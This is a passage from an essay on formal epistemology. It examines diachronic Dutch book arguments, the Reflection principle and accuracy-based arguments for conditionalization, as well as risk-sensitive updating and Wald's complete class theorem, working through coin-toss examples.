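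The argument also doesn't cover the case where Ben sincerely adopts Ada's plan but then stays at 1/2 when he sees the head. His prior and his plan agree before the toss, so the bookmaker can't find bets that guarantee Ben a loss.

### What the loss is supposed to prove

If Dan foresees these trades, he can refuse them. Maher raised this objection in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), building on work by Isaac Levi. Skyrms replies that refusing today doesn't protect Dan from a later loss. If the first toss lands heads, the bettor can still offer him 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on a second head, and Dan will by then find the price fair. By his credences before the toss, that ticket would be worth 68 pence, so he would lose 8 pence on the sale. Since he gives the first head probability 1/2, refusing today costs him 4 pence in expectation, and accepting costs him 4 pence for certain. If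 the bettor adds a tiny premium to every trade, Dan prefers the sure loss, because it involves more trades. The bettor also has a reason to come back, since anyone who shares Dan's prior and conditionalizes will expect to make 8 pence on the later purchase.

Skyrms's reply works only if Dan can't commit today to turning down the later offer. If he can, he avoids the sure loss, but he does so by arranging not to act on the credence he plans to have.

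Dan's loss is a poor reason to think him irrational. Few people meet bookmakers like this one, as Lewis remarks, and Alan Hájek has pointed out that the trades in a Dutch book can also be reversed. A bookmaker who took the opposite side of all three trades would give Dan a sure gain of 4 pence. Lewis instead takes the loss as a sign that Dan holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

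A ticket that pays £1 if both tosses land heads is worth 34 pence to Dan, because his prior gives that outcome a probability of 0.34. But he also plans to value the ticket at 60 pence if the first toss lands heads, and it will be worthless if the first toss lands tails. He thinks these equally likely, so the ticket is also worth 30 pence to him. The two valuations contradict each other, and the 4 pence between them is the bookmaker's profit. Ramsey read the one-time argument in much the same way. He thought that a person whose credences break the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were described. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, accordingly treats doubts about whether cunning bettors exist as doubts about a "dramatic device", and holds that they do not affect the underlying logic.

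### Beliefs, bets and other people

This reading still assumes that credences come with betting prices. Ramsey and de Finetti even defined credences by preferences among bets. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, rejects the definition because someone with no preferences could still have defective beliefs, for instance by being more confident of P than of "P or Q". Even a person with ordinary preferences may have reasons to turn down a fair bet, or to accept either of two bets but not both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who has four dollars and needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two gambles, but won't risk all four.

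Christensen proposes a looser connection, in which a credence of 0.68 *sanctions* a price of 68 pence as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the person would pay it. The encyclopedia objects that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault may not lie in the credences alone. That seems right, and it limits what the argument can establish about belief itself. The objection matters much less for an agent who values money linearly and maximises expected utility, because those assumptions already link the agent's credences to the prices it considers fair.

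Christensen had made a different objection in 1991, about comparing one person's beliefs at two times. Suppose Ada and Dan both see the first head, and Ada moves to a probability of 0.68 and Dan to 0.60. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from Dan for 60 pence, sell it to Ada for 68, and make 8 pence whatever happens next. Nobody concludes from this that Ada and Dan are jointly irrational or that either must adopt the other's view. Christensen asked why a disagreement between Dan on Monday and Dan on Tuesday should be a fault if a disagreement between two people is not.

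Skyrms and Brad Armendt answer that the conflict already exists on Monday, between Dan's prior and his plan. In a later paper, Christensen takes up this answer and points out that it makes the delayed trade unnecessary. If Dan's plan commits him now to 60 pence as the fair price after a head, then he should be willing now to sell for 60 pence the same conditional ticket that he buys for 68. Together with the side bet, these trades lock in a loss of 4 pence before anyone tosses the coin. This is an ordinary Dutch book at a single time. A time-slice theorist can accept the argument because it compares only attitudes that Dan holds at the same time, but for the same reason it leaves Dan free to drop the plan once he has seen the head.

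Christensen imagines knowing that, if he heard a friend was trying to give up smoking, he would become confident that the friend would succeed. This knowledge gives him no reason to bet on his friends today. Dan's commitment can give him a reason to bet only if he regards 0.60 as the reasonable credence to have after a head, and doesn't merely foresee that he will have it. Christensen thinks such an endorsement plausibly sanctions bets, though less obviously than a credence does.

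### The reflection principle

Much of the suspicion of Lewis's argument comes from *Reflection*, a principle that van Fraassen defended in 1984 with a Dutch book of the same design. Reflection requires that your present credence in A, conditional on your future credence in A being r, be r. Unlike conditionalization, it concerns what you now think of your future opinions, however you form them.

Most philosophers think Reflection is false. Maher's counterexample is someone who might become sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. Reflection requires them to be sure now that, if they did become sure, they would be right. William Talbott's counterexample involves only ordinary forgetting. Someone who had spaghetti last night, and has it about one night in ten, expects that in a year they will give a probability of 0.1 to having had it on that date. Even assuming they will, they should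 still be nearly certain today that they had it.

Yet a bookmaker can apparently exploit the drinker just as he exploits Dan. Say the drinker gives probability 1/2 to becoming sure they can drive safely, and only 0.1 to being right if they do become sure. The bookmaker buys from them, for 10 pence, a conditional ticket that pays £1 if they can drive safely, and sells it back for £1 once they are sure. He also sells them a side bet that costs 45 pence and pays 90 if they become sure, so they lose 45 pence overall whether or not they become sure. If this doesn't show that the drinker's present distrust is irrational, it is unclear why the trades with Dan should show anything about him.

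Van Fraassen accepts both principles. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), he holds that when you state your probability for something, you are making a commitment and not just describing yourself, so it is odd to disown your future statements in advance. Without relying on Dutch books, van Fraassen (1995) generalizes Reflection and answers cases like that of Ulysses, who knew the sirens' song would derange him.

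Others look for a difference between the two books. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds it in what the bookmaker has to detect. The trades with the drinker work only if the bookmaker can tell without fail whether the drinker has become sure. If the drinker has and the bookmaker doesn't notice, nobody resells the ticket, and a drinker who can't drive safely ends up 55 pence ahead. Against Dan, the bookmaker needs to know the plan and see the coin, but doesn't have to detect Dan's state of mind. The contrast is real but narrower than it looks, because a bookmaker who misread the coin would also fail to buy Dan's ticket back, and Lewis's set-up excludes such mistakes. Rachael Briggs has proposed a "suppositional test" for distinguishing the two kinds of book, but Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, rejects it because it misclassifies certain cases of self-doubt.

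A clearer difference is that Dan thinks 0.60 would be a reasonable response to a head, while the drinker does not think the certainty that ten drinks would bring is reasonable. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2013 online essay, restricts Reflection to credences the agent plans to adopt on an evidence partition. It treats this restricted principle as equivalent to planning to conditionalize, and uses it to prove Lewis's result and its converse. Under the restricted principle, each planned set of credences must assign 1 to the evidence it responds to, and the prior must be a weighted average of the planned sets. Dan plans to have a credence in two heads of 0.60 after a first head and 0 after a first tail. The weights must both be 1/2 to match his credence in a first head, so the average is 0.30. His prior is 0.34, so his plan violates the principle.

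The average has to be right for every proposition, not just the one the bettor cares about. Christensen gives the example of a poker guide with two misprints, one too high and one too low, that cancel out. A reader could trust its figures on the whole while knowing that particular entries were wrong. Ben's plan to stay at 0.5 for a second head also has errors that cancel out, since 0.5 is too low after a first head and too high after a first tail. Given that his later credence in a second head will be 0.5, his present credence in it is also 0.5. But his mistake appears when the proposition is that both tosses land heads. He plans to give that 0.5 after a first head and 0 after a first tail, yet given that his later credence in it will be 0.5, his present credence is 0.68.

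## Deriving the rule from expected accuracy

The derivations based on ticket-buying plans and bets with a bookmaker use money to measure how good credences are. A third derivation uses closeness to the truth. If the second toss lands heads, a credence of 0.68 in that outcome was closer to the truth than Ben's 0.5, even if nobody was selling tickets. Greaves and Wallace give each set of credences a value that depends only on the credences and the actual state, and prove that planning to conditionalize maximises the expected value. Their proof has the same structure as the one for tickets, but with a measure of accuracy in place of money.

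### Scoring a credence

Penalties are easiest to work with, so lower scores are better here. The *Brier score* penalises a credence q in a proposition by (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and by q² if it is false. *Log loss*, the usual training loss for sequence predictors, is −log q if the proposition is true and −log(1 − q) if it is false. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The penalty for a credence of 1/2 is 1 bit either way. For a credence of 0.8, it is 0.32 bits if the proposition is true and 2.32 bits if it is false. The penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite.

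Both scores are *strictly proper*: if we calculate expected penalties by any probability function p, then p itself has a lower expected penalty than every alternative. For the Brier score, someone with credence p who considers adopting q instead faces an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. For log loss the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope is zero only at q = p. Plain distance from the truth, 1 − q or q, isn't proper. At a credence of 0.68, its expected value is 0.68 − 0.36q, which keeps falling as q rises. A person who cared about that score would want to become certain of a second head without learning anything new.

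James Joyce used this oddity to argue that a score should be strictly proper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a score isn't strictly proper, then some probability function rates an alternative at least as highly as itself. Somebody with those credences could rationally switch to the alternative, so those credences can't be the only rational response to any body of evidence. But Joyce holds that every probability function is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

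A betting problem also leads to strict propriety. Suppose a seller will offer Ada a ticket that pays £1 on a second head, at a price drawn at random between zero and £1, and she buys whenever the price is below her credence q. If the toss lands heads, her average loss compared with someone who knows the result is (1 − q)²/2 pounds, because she misses the bargains priced between q and 1. If it lands tails, her average loss is q²/2 pounds, because she buys the tickets priced below q. Her average shortfall is therefore half her Brier score, so accuracy measured this way reflects how much a credence is worth to someone who doesn't know which bets she will be offered.

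### The theorem and the coin

Take an evidence partition E₁, …, Eₙ and a plan that prescribes credences Rᵢ after each Eᵢ. Write I(Rᵢ, s) for the penalty on Rᵢ when the state is s. The plan's expected penalty by the prior P is

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × [ Σ(s in Eᵢ) P(s | Eᵢ) × I(Rᵢ, s) ].

Each bracket is the expected penalty of Rᵢ, calculated using the prior conditional on Eᵢ. Those conditional probabilities form a probability function, so by strict propriety the bracket is smallest exactly when Rᵢ equals them. As with the tickets, we can minimize each bracket separately, so the best plan is to conditionalize on every Eᵢ that has positive prior probability.

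The plan has to prescribe the same credences in all states that produce the same evidence, since otherwise "be certain of the truth" would have the highest expected accuracy. The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that when they don't, the best plan can differ from conditioning on the evidence.

Peter Brown used the same technique in 1976 for practical decisions, valuing an updating plan by the acts it leads you to choose. Pettigrew sets out the two proofs side by side in *Bayesian epistemology III* (2012). In any single decision, such as whether to buy the 60-pence ticket, another plan may do as well as conditionalizing. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Pettigrew and Briggs point out that every departure from conditionalizing does worse on some set of options, but a strictly proper score penalises every departure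 without our having to find a decision in which it does worse.

In the coin example, we can score each plan's forecast of the second toss. After a first head, Ada's expected log loss is 0.68 × 0.556 + 0.32 × 1.644, or about 0.904 bits, and by symmetry it is the same after a first tail. Someone who thinks the first toss settles which coin it is will give heads a probability of 0.8 after a head and 0.2 after a tail.

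| Plan | Credence in a second head after a head, after a tail | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize (Ada) | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.904 | 0.218 |
| Treat the first toss as decisive | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.962 | 0.232 |
| Ignore the first toss (Ben) | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Move the wrong way (Cleo) | 0.32, 0.68 | 1.296 | 0.347 |

The first toss can improve the forecast by 0.096 bits, and treating it as decisive loses more than half of that improvement. These figures determine only Ada's credence in a second head. To determine her credences in the two biases as well, we would score her on the whole state, for instance by the negative logarithm of her credence in the actual state.

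### Whether the argument is circular

The argument isn't circular, at least as an argument about plans, even though the expectation in the theorem comes from the agent's own prior. Ada uses her prior to compare plans just as she uses it to price a ticket, and everything in the calculation belongs to a single time. The conditional probabilities come from regrouping the sum, so the calculation needs no premise about changing one's mind.

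However, the theorem shows only that Ben's plan has worse expected accuracy under his own prior, not that people who conditionalize are in fact more accurate. Suppose the coin is really fair, a possibility the prior excludes. Ada leans towards whichever side came up first, is right half the time, and averages about 1.10 bits. Ben does better, averaging 1 bit. He had no reason to expect this, since he too was sure that the coin was biased, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

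Pettigrew and Briggs ask why an agent should use their prior to choose an updating plan. If the reason is that the evidence uniquely supports that prior, the theorem covers only people whose priors have that support. If the reason is merely that the prior is the agent's own, failing to plan to conditionalize is like buying a lottery ticket, which is unwise by the buyer's own credences but consistent, and sometimes wins. The second reason seems good enough for an argument about planning, but it doesn't establish the inconsistency that Lewis's betting argument was meant to reveal.

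### Comparing plans state by state

To support that stronger charge, Pettigrew and Briggs drop the expectation and score a prior and a plan together. In each state, the penalty on the pair is the penalty on the prior plus the penalty on the credences the plan prescribes there. They prove that if the plan doesn't conditionalize the prior, some other pair has a lower total penalty in every state.

In Ben's case, for example, we can keep the arithmetic short by dividing the possibilities into two heads, a head then a tail, and a first tail, and adding up the Brier penalties on all three. Ben's prior gives them 0.34, 0.16 and 0.50, and after a first head he plans to give 0.5 to each of the first two. An alternative pair of prior and plan starts with 0.28, 0.22 and 0.50 and gives two heads 0.56 after a first head, as conditionalizing requires, since 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56. Both plans assign probability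 1 to a first tail if the first toss lands tails.

| Outcome | Ben's total penalty | Alternative's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1.2112 | 1.2040 |
| A head, then a tail | 1.5712 | 1.5640 |
| First toss tails | 0.3912 | 0.3768 |

The proof treats Ben's prior and plan together as a single point in space. For each state, it marks a second point by replacing his prior, and the credences he would adopt in that state, with the truth in that state. Pettigrew and Briggs show that a plan conditionalizes the prior exactly when the pair's point is a weighted average of its marked points. Ben's point isn't, so it lies outside the region the marked points enclose, and moving it to the nearest point of that region brings it closer to every marked point.

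Like Lewis's bookmaker argument, this argument shows that Ben's prior and plan conflict, but not which is at fault. It therefore doesn't show that he should move to 0.68. The pair that beats his has a different prior, and he could also end the conflict by keeping his plan and giving 0.25 to each outcome that begins with a head. Pettigrew and Briggs accept this. In their example, you buy cinema tickets in the morning, change your mind, and sell them at a small loss in the afternoon. You would have had more money if you had done neither, but you weren't obliged to still want to see the film in the afternoon.

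The argument also assumes that accuracy at different times can be added together. A time-slice theorist can reply that each set of credences only has to do well at its own time, and Pettigrew and Briggs admit that they aren't sure how to settle that dispute.

One part of their theorem was wrong as stated. They claimed that if a prior and plan obey the laws of probability and the plan conditionalizes, no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample involving evidence with zero prior probability, for which conditionalization doesn't specify what to believe. Someone certain that the first toss will land heads could plan to remain certain of heads even after seeing tails. This plan meets the definition of conditionalizing, but planning to believe the toss landed tails after seeing tails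 is better if it does and no worse otherwise. Nielsen repairs the result by requiring that a plan always give credence 1 to what the agent has learned. The original argument then works. Nielsen also proves that if a prior breaks the laws of probability, another prior and plan do better in every state. Pettigrew and Briggs had shown only that another prior and plan do at least as well in every state and better in some.

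The combined result would derive both the laws of probability and the updating plan from one measure of accuracy. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) disputes this, and argues that measures of inaccuracy must meet a neglected constraint on how they behave over time. Under that constraint, some measures in the literature support conditionalization and others support the laws of probability, but none supports both. If the paper is right, the argument may still work for Ben, who already has probabilities, but not for someone who needs a reason to have them.

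### Choosing a posterior after learning

All of this concerns plans, and Ben can adopt the right plan but fail to carry it out. In 2010, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argued directly about someone who has already learned E, saying that this person should adopt the credences with the lowest expected penalty. The expected penalty is calculated by weighting the penalty in each state by the person's prior credence in that state, then adding up the results for only the states in which E is true.

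After a first head, Ben's prior leaves a weight of 0.34 on a second head and 0.16 on a second tail. Under log loss, he should choose q to minimise −0.34 log q − 0.16 log(1 − q). The weights sum to 0.5 rather than 1, but doubling both doesn't move the minimum, which is at q = 0.68. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* proves the general case the same way, by applying strict propriety to the conditional probabilities and then multiplying through by the prior probability of E. This argument relies on an unusual decision rule, an expectation that leaves out some of the states, but it doesn't need a list of the other things Ben might have learned or a premise about keeping to plans.

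Dmitri Gallow raised two objections to that rule. The first is that the standard defences of maximising expected utility don't support it, partly because the weights don't sum to 1. The second is that it has people ignore states that their evidence excludes, which looks like a norm about respecting evidence that someone who values only accuracy has no obvious reason to accept. Gallow proposed keeping every state in the sum but giving all credences the same fixed value in the excluded ones, which also leads to conditionalization. Pettigrew adopted this remedy for a time, then returned to the original rule in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*. Pettigrew answers the second objection by arguing that caring about accuracy means caring about how accurate your credences actually are, and evidence bears on that by showing which states aren't actual.

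To answer the first, Pettigrew derives the decision rule from conditions on preference. The important condition applies when two options differ in only two states, and those states are both compatible with the evidence and equally probable under the prior. If one option is better in the first state by exactly as much as the other is better in the second, the agent must be indifferent between them.

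Ben can reject that condition. Before the toss he gave 0.08 each to "bias 0.8, a head then a tail" and "bias 0.2, a head then a tail". After the head, his credences in them are 0.1 and 0.4. Weighting the two equally means choosing by the old ratio, which he no longer accepts. Pettigrew and Briggs make the related point that the old credences don't take account of the new evidence, so it isn't obvious that anyone should still consult them. The worry about circularity has much more force here than it had against the plan, because keeping the prior's relative weights among the surviving states is most of what the rule requires.

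### Agents who are sensitive to risk

The theorem about plans also assumes that agents should maximise expected value. Lara Buchak defends a theory that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p², an even chance of utility 10 or 0 is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

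Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, work out what such an agent should plan to believe. The usual scores are unsuitable, because an agent with r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.8 would rate 0.64 above its own credence by the Brier score, and having moved to 0.64 it would prefer 1/2. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use scores adjusted to r, by which every credence again rates itself best. (They note that the argument of Pettigrew and Briggs makes a hidden assumption here, because it relies on strictly proper scores in the ordinary sense.)

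Even with adjusted scores, the best plan is usually not to conditionalize. Suppose the agent will learn whether E is true, gives E probability 1/2, and gives X probability 0.7 if E is true and 0.8 if it is false. With r(p) = p², the best plan is to keep its probability for X at 0.75 whatever it learns. For this agent, the risk of moving in the wrong direction outweighs the expected gain from responding to the evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that, if this kind of caution is rational, it can even be commendable to avoid evidence. Ada's coin is an exception, because its symmetry makes conditionalizing the best plan for this agent too.

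Campbell-Moore and Salow nevertheless conclude that accuracy gives risk-sensitive agents no reason to do anything but conditionalize. If such an agent waits until it has learned E and then compares possible credences over the remaining states as Leitgeb and Pettigrew propose, conditionalizing is best. This later choice differs from the agent's plan, and Campbell-Moore and Salow favor the later choice because risk-sensitive agents can't always be bound by their best plans.

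They argue for this with Maurice Allais's lottery of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, while the risky one pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same on both options, either $1 million or nothing depending on the version. Many people choose the safe option when those tickets pay $1 million and the risky one when they pay nothing. These choices violate Savage's P2, but Buchak's theory is designed to allow them. Once people learn that their ticket is among the first 11, however, the two versions offer the same choice. As in Ellsberg's urn, anyone who ignores the excluded tickets must then depart from the best plan in one version.

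This defence gives up the argument from plans and relies only on the argument for posteriors. For some forms of r, it also requires rescaling either the surviving credences or r itself before comparing options, and Campbell-Moore and Salow say they aren't sure whether this rescaling already assumes conditionalization.

### Groups that average their opinions

In *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017), Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers report simulations in which a non-Bayesian rule outperformed Bayes' rule in groups whose members also learn from each other. All members start with the same prior, and their coins have the same unknown bias. In each of many rounds, every member tosses their own coin, updates on the result, and then averages their credences with those of some other members. Douven and Wenmackers compared rules for updating on the toss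 by the average accuracy of the resulting credences across all members and rounds.

The successful rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, as Bayes' rule does. It then adds a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the two biases from Ada's coin and a bonus of 0.1, a first head would raise the credence in the 0.8 bias to (0.4 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, compared with 0.80 from conditionalizing.

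Pettigrew replies that everyone in the simulation makes the same mistake throughout, which is to average their credences instead of conditionalizing on other people's. When one step of a procedure is faulty, a second departure can partly correct for it. The simulation doesn't conflict with the theorem, which compares plans for responding to everything an agent learns. In the simulation, each member's final credence also depends on the averaging, so the private credence that scores best by itself need not lead to the best result. If people can't help averaging, the bonus may be good advice for them.

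A group of two shows why the bonus helps. Suppose each member tosses a head and moves to 0.80. Averaging leaves both at 0.80, as if the second head added no evidence, and the bonus raises them only to 0.83. But because they started with the same prior, each can infer from the other's 0.80 that the other also saw a head. Two heads multiply the odds on the 0.8 bias by sixteen, so conditionalizing on both would take them to 0.94.

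## Deriving a prior from undominated behaviour

The arguments from betting and accuracy start with an agent who already has a prior. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald started from behaviour instead. He compared ways of responding to evidence by how well they do in each state, without assigning probabilities to the states. In finite problems, any way of responding that cannot be improved in one state without doing worse in another can be reached by adopting a prior and conditionalizing on it.

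### Losses in each state

For now, a state is just the bias of the coin. A *decision rule* assigns an act to each possible observation. Its expected loss in a given state is its average loss over the observations, weighted by how likely each observation is in that state. These weights are chances, such as the 0.8 coin's tendency to land heads, so we can calculate them without having a credence in any state.

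Suppose Ada must guess the bias after one toss and loses 1 if she is wrong. If she guesses 0.8 after a head and 0.2 after a tail, she goes wrong only when the toss is misleading, which happens a fifth of the time with either coin. There are three other rules:

| Rule | Expected loss if bias is 0.2 | Expected loss if bias is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the toss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always guess 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
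| Always guess 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse the toss | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Following the toss dominates reversing it, and the other three rules are admissible.

If an agent has credence p that the bias is 0.8, following the toss has an expected loss of 0.2 whatever p is, always guessing 0.2 has an expected loss of p, and always guessing 0.8 has an expected loss of 1 − p. Following the toss is therefore best for any p between 0.2 and 0.8, a constant guess is best outside that range, and reversing the toss is never best.

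Conditionalizing leads to the same choices. If Ada's prior credence in the 0.8 coin is 0.7, a tail lowers it to about 0.37, so she should switch her guess to 0.2. If her prior is 0.9, a tail lowers it only to about 0.69, so she should still guess 0.8. The two methods agree because the sum splits, as it did for the tickets.

### The separating line

The *complete class theorem* generalises the pattern in the table. If there are finitely many states, observations and acts, and the agent may choose between rules at random, then every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside the class, some rule in the class dominates it. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers the finite case.

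To prove it for two states, we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two states. Choosing between two rules at random gives a point on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex set, here the quadrilateral whose corners are the rules in the table. Suppose an admissible rule is at point r. The points that would dominate it lie directly below r, directly to its left, or both below and to the left. They also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable because r is admissible.

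Two shapes without dents that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line. We can write the line as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = c, with the achievable points on the side where the sum is at least c and the dominating region on the side where it is at most c. Neither weight can be negative, because the dominating region extends down and left forever, and with a negative weight, moving far enough in one of those directions would push the sum above c. The point r must lie on the line, because it is achievable but has points of the dominating region arbitrarily close to it. So no achievable rule has a smaller weighted sum than r. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior, and the weighted sum is the expected loss under that prior. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

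Ada's rule is at (0.2, 0.2), and the line through that point on which the two losses add up to 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for each bias. The line can also tilt around that corner until it lies along an edge of the figure, which happens when the prior probability of the 0.8 bias reaches 0.2 or 0.8.

### From priors back to admissible rules

Conversely, a rule that is optimal for a prior is admissible if the prior gives every state positive probability. Any rule that dominated it would have a lower expected loss under that prior, so the original rule couldn't have been optimal.

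Someone whose prior excludes a state may choose an inadmissible rule. Suppose the coin is either the 0.2 coin or a two-headed one. Someone certain that it has two heads may plan to guess "two-headed" even after a tail, because they expect never to see one. That rule always loses if the coin is the 0.2 coin. It is dominated by the rule of guessing "two-headed" only after a head, which loses a fifth of the time with the 0.2 coin and never with the two-headed one.

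In finite problems, a rule is admissible exactly when it is optimal for some prior that excludes no state. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) builds on this known result. The equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many acts. Demski corrected a statement of the theorem in the online essay *Complete Class* (2018) after a reader pointed out such a case. In the reader's example, someone forecasts a single coin toss under the Brier score and always gives heads a probability of zero. No other forecast scores as well if the coin lands tails, so the rule is admissible, but it is optimal only for a prior that rules out heads.

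With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be optimal for any prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give the example of estimating an unknown quantity from a measurement with bell-shaped error, where the loss is the square of the mistake. Reporting the measurement itself is admissible. But a bell-shaped prior centred on zero pulls the estimate towards zero, and the pull weakens as the prior spreads out but never vanishes. Statisticians recover the rule as a limit of such estimates, or by using an "improper" prior that spreads its weight evenly over the number line and so has no finite total. However, a limit of such estimates can be inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that reporting the measurements is inadmissible when there are three or more quantities to estimate at once.

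Wald excluded these cases by assuming strong compactness and continuity conditions. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser avoid these conditions by letting a prior give a state infinitesimal weight, which is more than zero but less than any ordinary positive number. An admissible rule is then optimal, among ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state at least infinitesimal weight.

### Improving on a rule without exploiting anyone

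Demski considers the theorem a more purely consequentialist foundation than betting arguments, in the sense that it evaluates a choice by its results in the decision the agent actually faces. Lewis's argument concerns what would happen to Dan if he met a bookmaker, and Demski sees no consequentialist reason to let hypothetical bets constrain real decisions. A dominance argument doesn't need an exploiter, because it gives people a reason to change their choice by identifying a better option.

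It can do this for Ben. Whichever coin is tossed, his expected Brier penalty for the second toss is 0.25 and Ada's is about 0.218, so he can see without a prior that her plan is better.

But the comparison uses each coin's chance of heads, so it assumes some probabilities in an argument meant to show that people should have them. Demski removes these chances by describing states more fully. For example, instead of one state that specifies only the true temperature, Demski uses two, one in which the thermometer is right and one in which it is wrong. Each state then determines the observation, so every chance is 0 or 1, and the theorem still holds.

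This move has a serious drawback, because it removes the case against Ben. Suppose the states are the four possible results of two tosses. Ben's penalty is 0.25 in all of them, while Ada's is about 0.10 if the tosses match and 0.46 if they differ, so her rule no longer dominates his. Ben's rule is optimal for a prior that treats the coin as fair, and even Cleo's is optimal for a prior on which the coin tends to alternate. In general, suppose each state produces exactly one observation. For each observation, we can choose any response that is undominated among the states compatible with it, and find conditional probabilities that favour that response. We can then combine these probabilities into a single prior, using any weights for the observations. Dominance therefore doesn't constrain how responses to different observations should fit together.

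It doesn't connect them to an earlier opinion either, unless the rule also covers choices made before the evidence arrives. Dan's trades with the bookmaker follow a rule of that kind, and declining them all dominates accepting them all, but this is the same argument as Lewis's.

The probabilities used for random choice are harder to remove. In Demski's example, three acts are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither risky act dominates the safe act, (2, 2), but the safe act is not the best choice under any prior, because at least one risky act always has an expected value of 5.5 or more. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky acts does dominate the safe act, because its expected value is 5.5 in both worlds.

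Demski sketches a way to avoid assuming probabilities for the coin by including the result of its toss in the description of the world. Demski argues that admissibility then replaces one of the usual axioms for expected utility, and that a theorem by Marcus Pivato yields numerical utilities, though some may be infinite. But splitting each world by the result of the toss also removes the dominance. If the coin selects the act worth (1, 10), the agent gets 1 in the first world instead of 2, and that combination of world and toss result is now a separate state. To restore the argument, we have to assume that the agent doesn't care which side of the coin selects which act. This assumption is modest, but it is close to assuming that the two sides are equally probable.

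### A prior that nobody need hold

The theorem derives a prior from a person's behaviour, but the person may not hold that prior. Following the toss fits every prior from 0.2 to 0.8, even when someone does it only because a friend told them to. Ben, whose confidence is 1/2 after any toss, might get into the habit of always guessing 0.8. His rule would be admissible, but the priors that fit it give that coin a probability of at least 0.8. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that, in general, a choice can maximise some weighted sum even if nobody reached it by maximising, and Demski largely agreed.

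Some philosophers would see less of a gap here. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, describes it as promising to define credences partly by the choices they dispose someone to make. But one rule for one problem is weak evidence of a disposition. Forecasts of the second toss reveal more than guesses about the bias, since only an even prior leads to forecasts of 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one prior over another, so it provides no objection to Ben's habit.

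Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that it takes little to count as Bayesian in this sense. A *minimax* chooser picks the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss, without assigning probabilities to states. For Ada's coin, that rule is to follow the toss, which is also the best rule for an even prior. According to Kuzmics, people who choose among rules in Wald's way may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but they always choose as if they were maximising it.

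This bears on Ellsberg's puzzle about bets with unknown odds. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives a version in which one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A cautious person may prefer to bet on white from the known urn over either colour from the unknown urn, though no prior supports that choice. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that you can toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. You then have a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is better than 49%.

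Sometimes people can use the evidence itself to randomize, as they would a coin. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) showed 27 people two balls drawn, with replacement, from an urn of green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Beforehand, each person chose a bet for every possible pair of draws: green or yellow from that urn, or white from another urn where it had a 49% chance. The most common rule, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on a colour if it was drawn twice and on white if the draws differed. When the draws differ, it is better to bet on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. These two sequences are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so these bets win half the time, compared with 49% for white. In all, 18 of the 27 chose a dominated rule, so people can't be relied on to produce the undominated behaviour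 that the theorem is about.

Randomizing still matters in this experiment. No single alternative dominates the rule of betting on white if both draws are yellow and on green otherwise, yet that rule isn't optimal for any prior.

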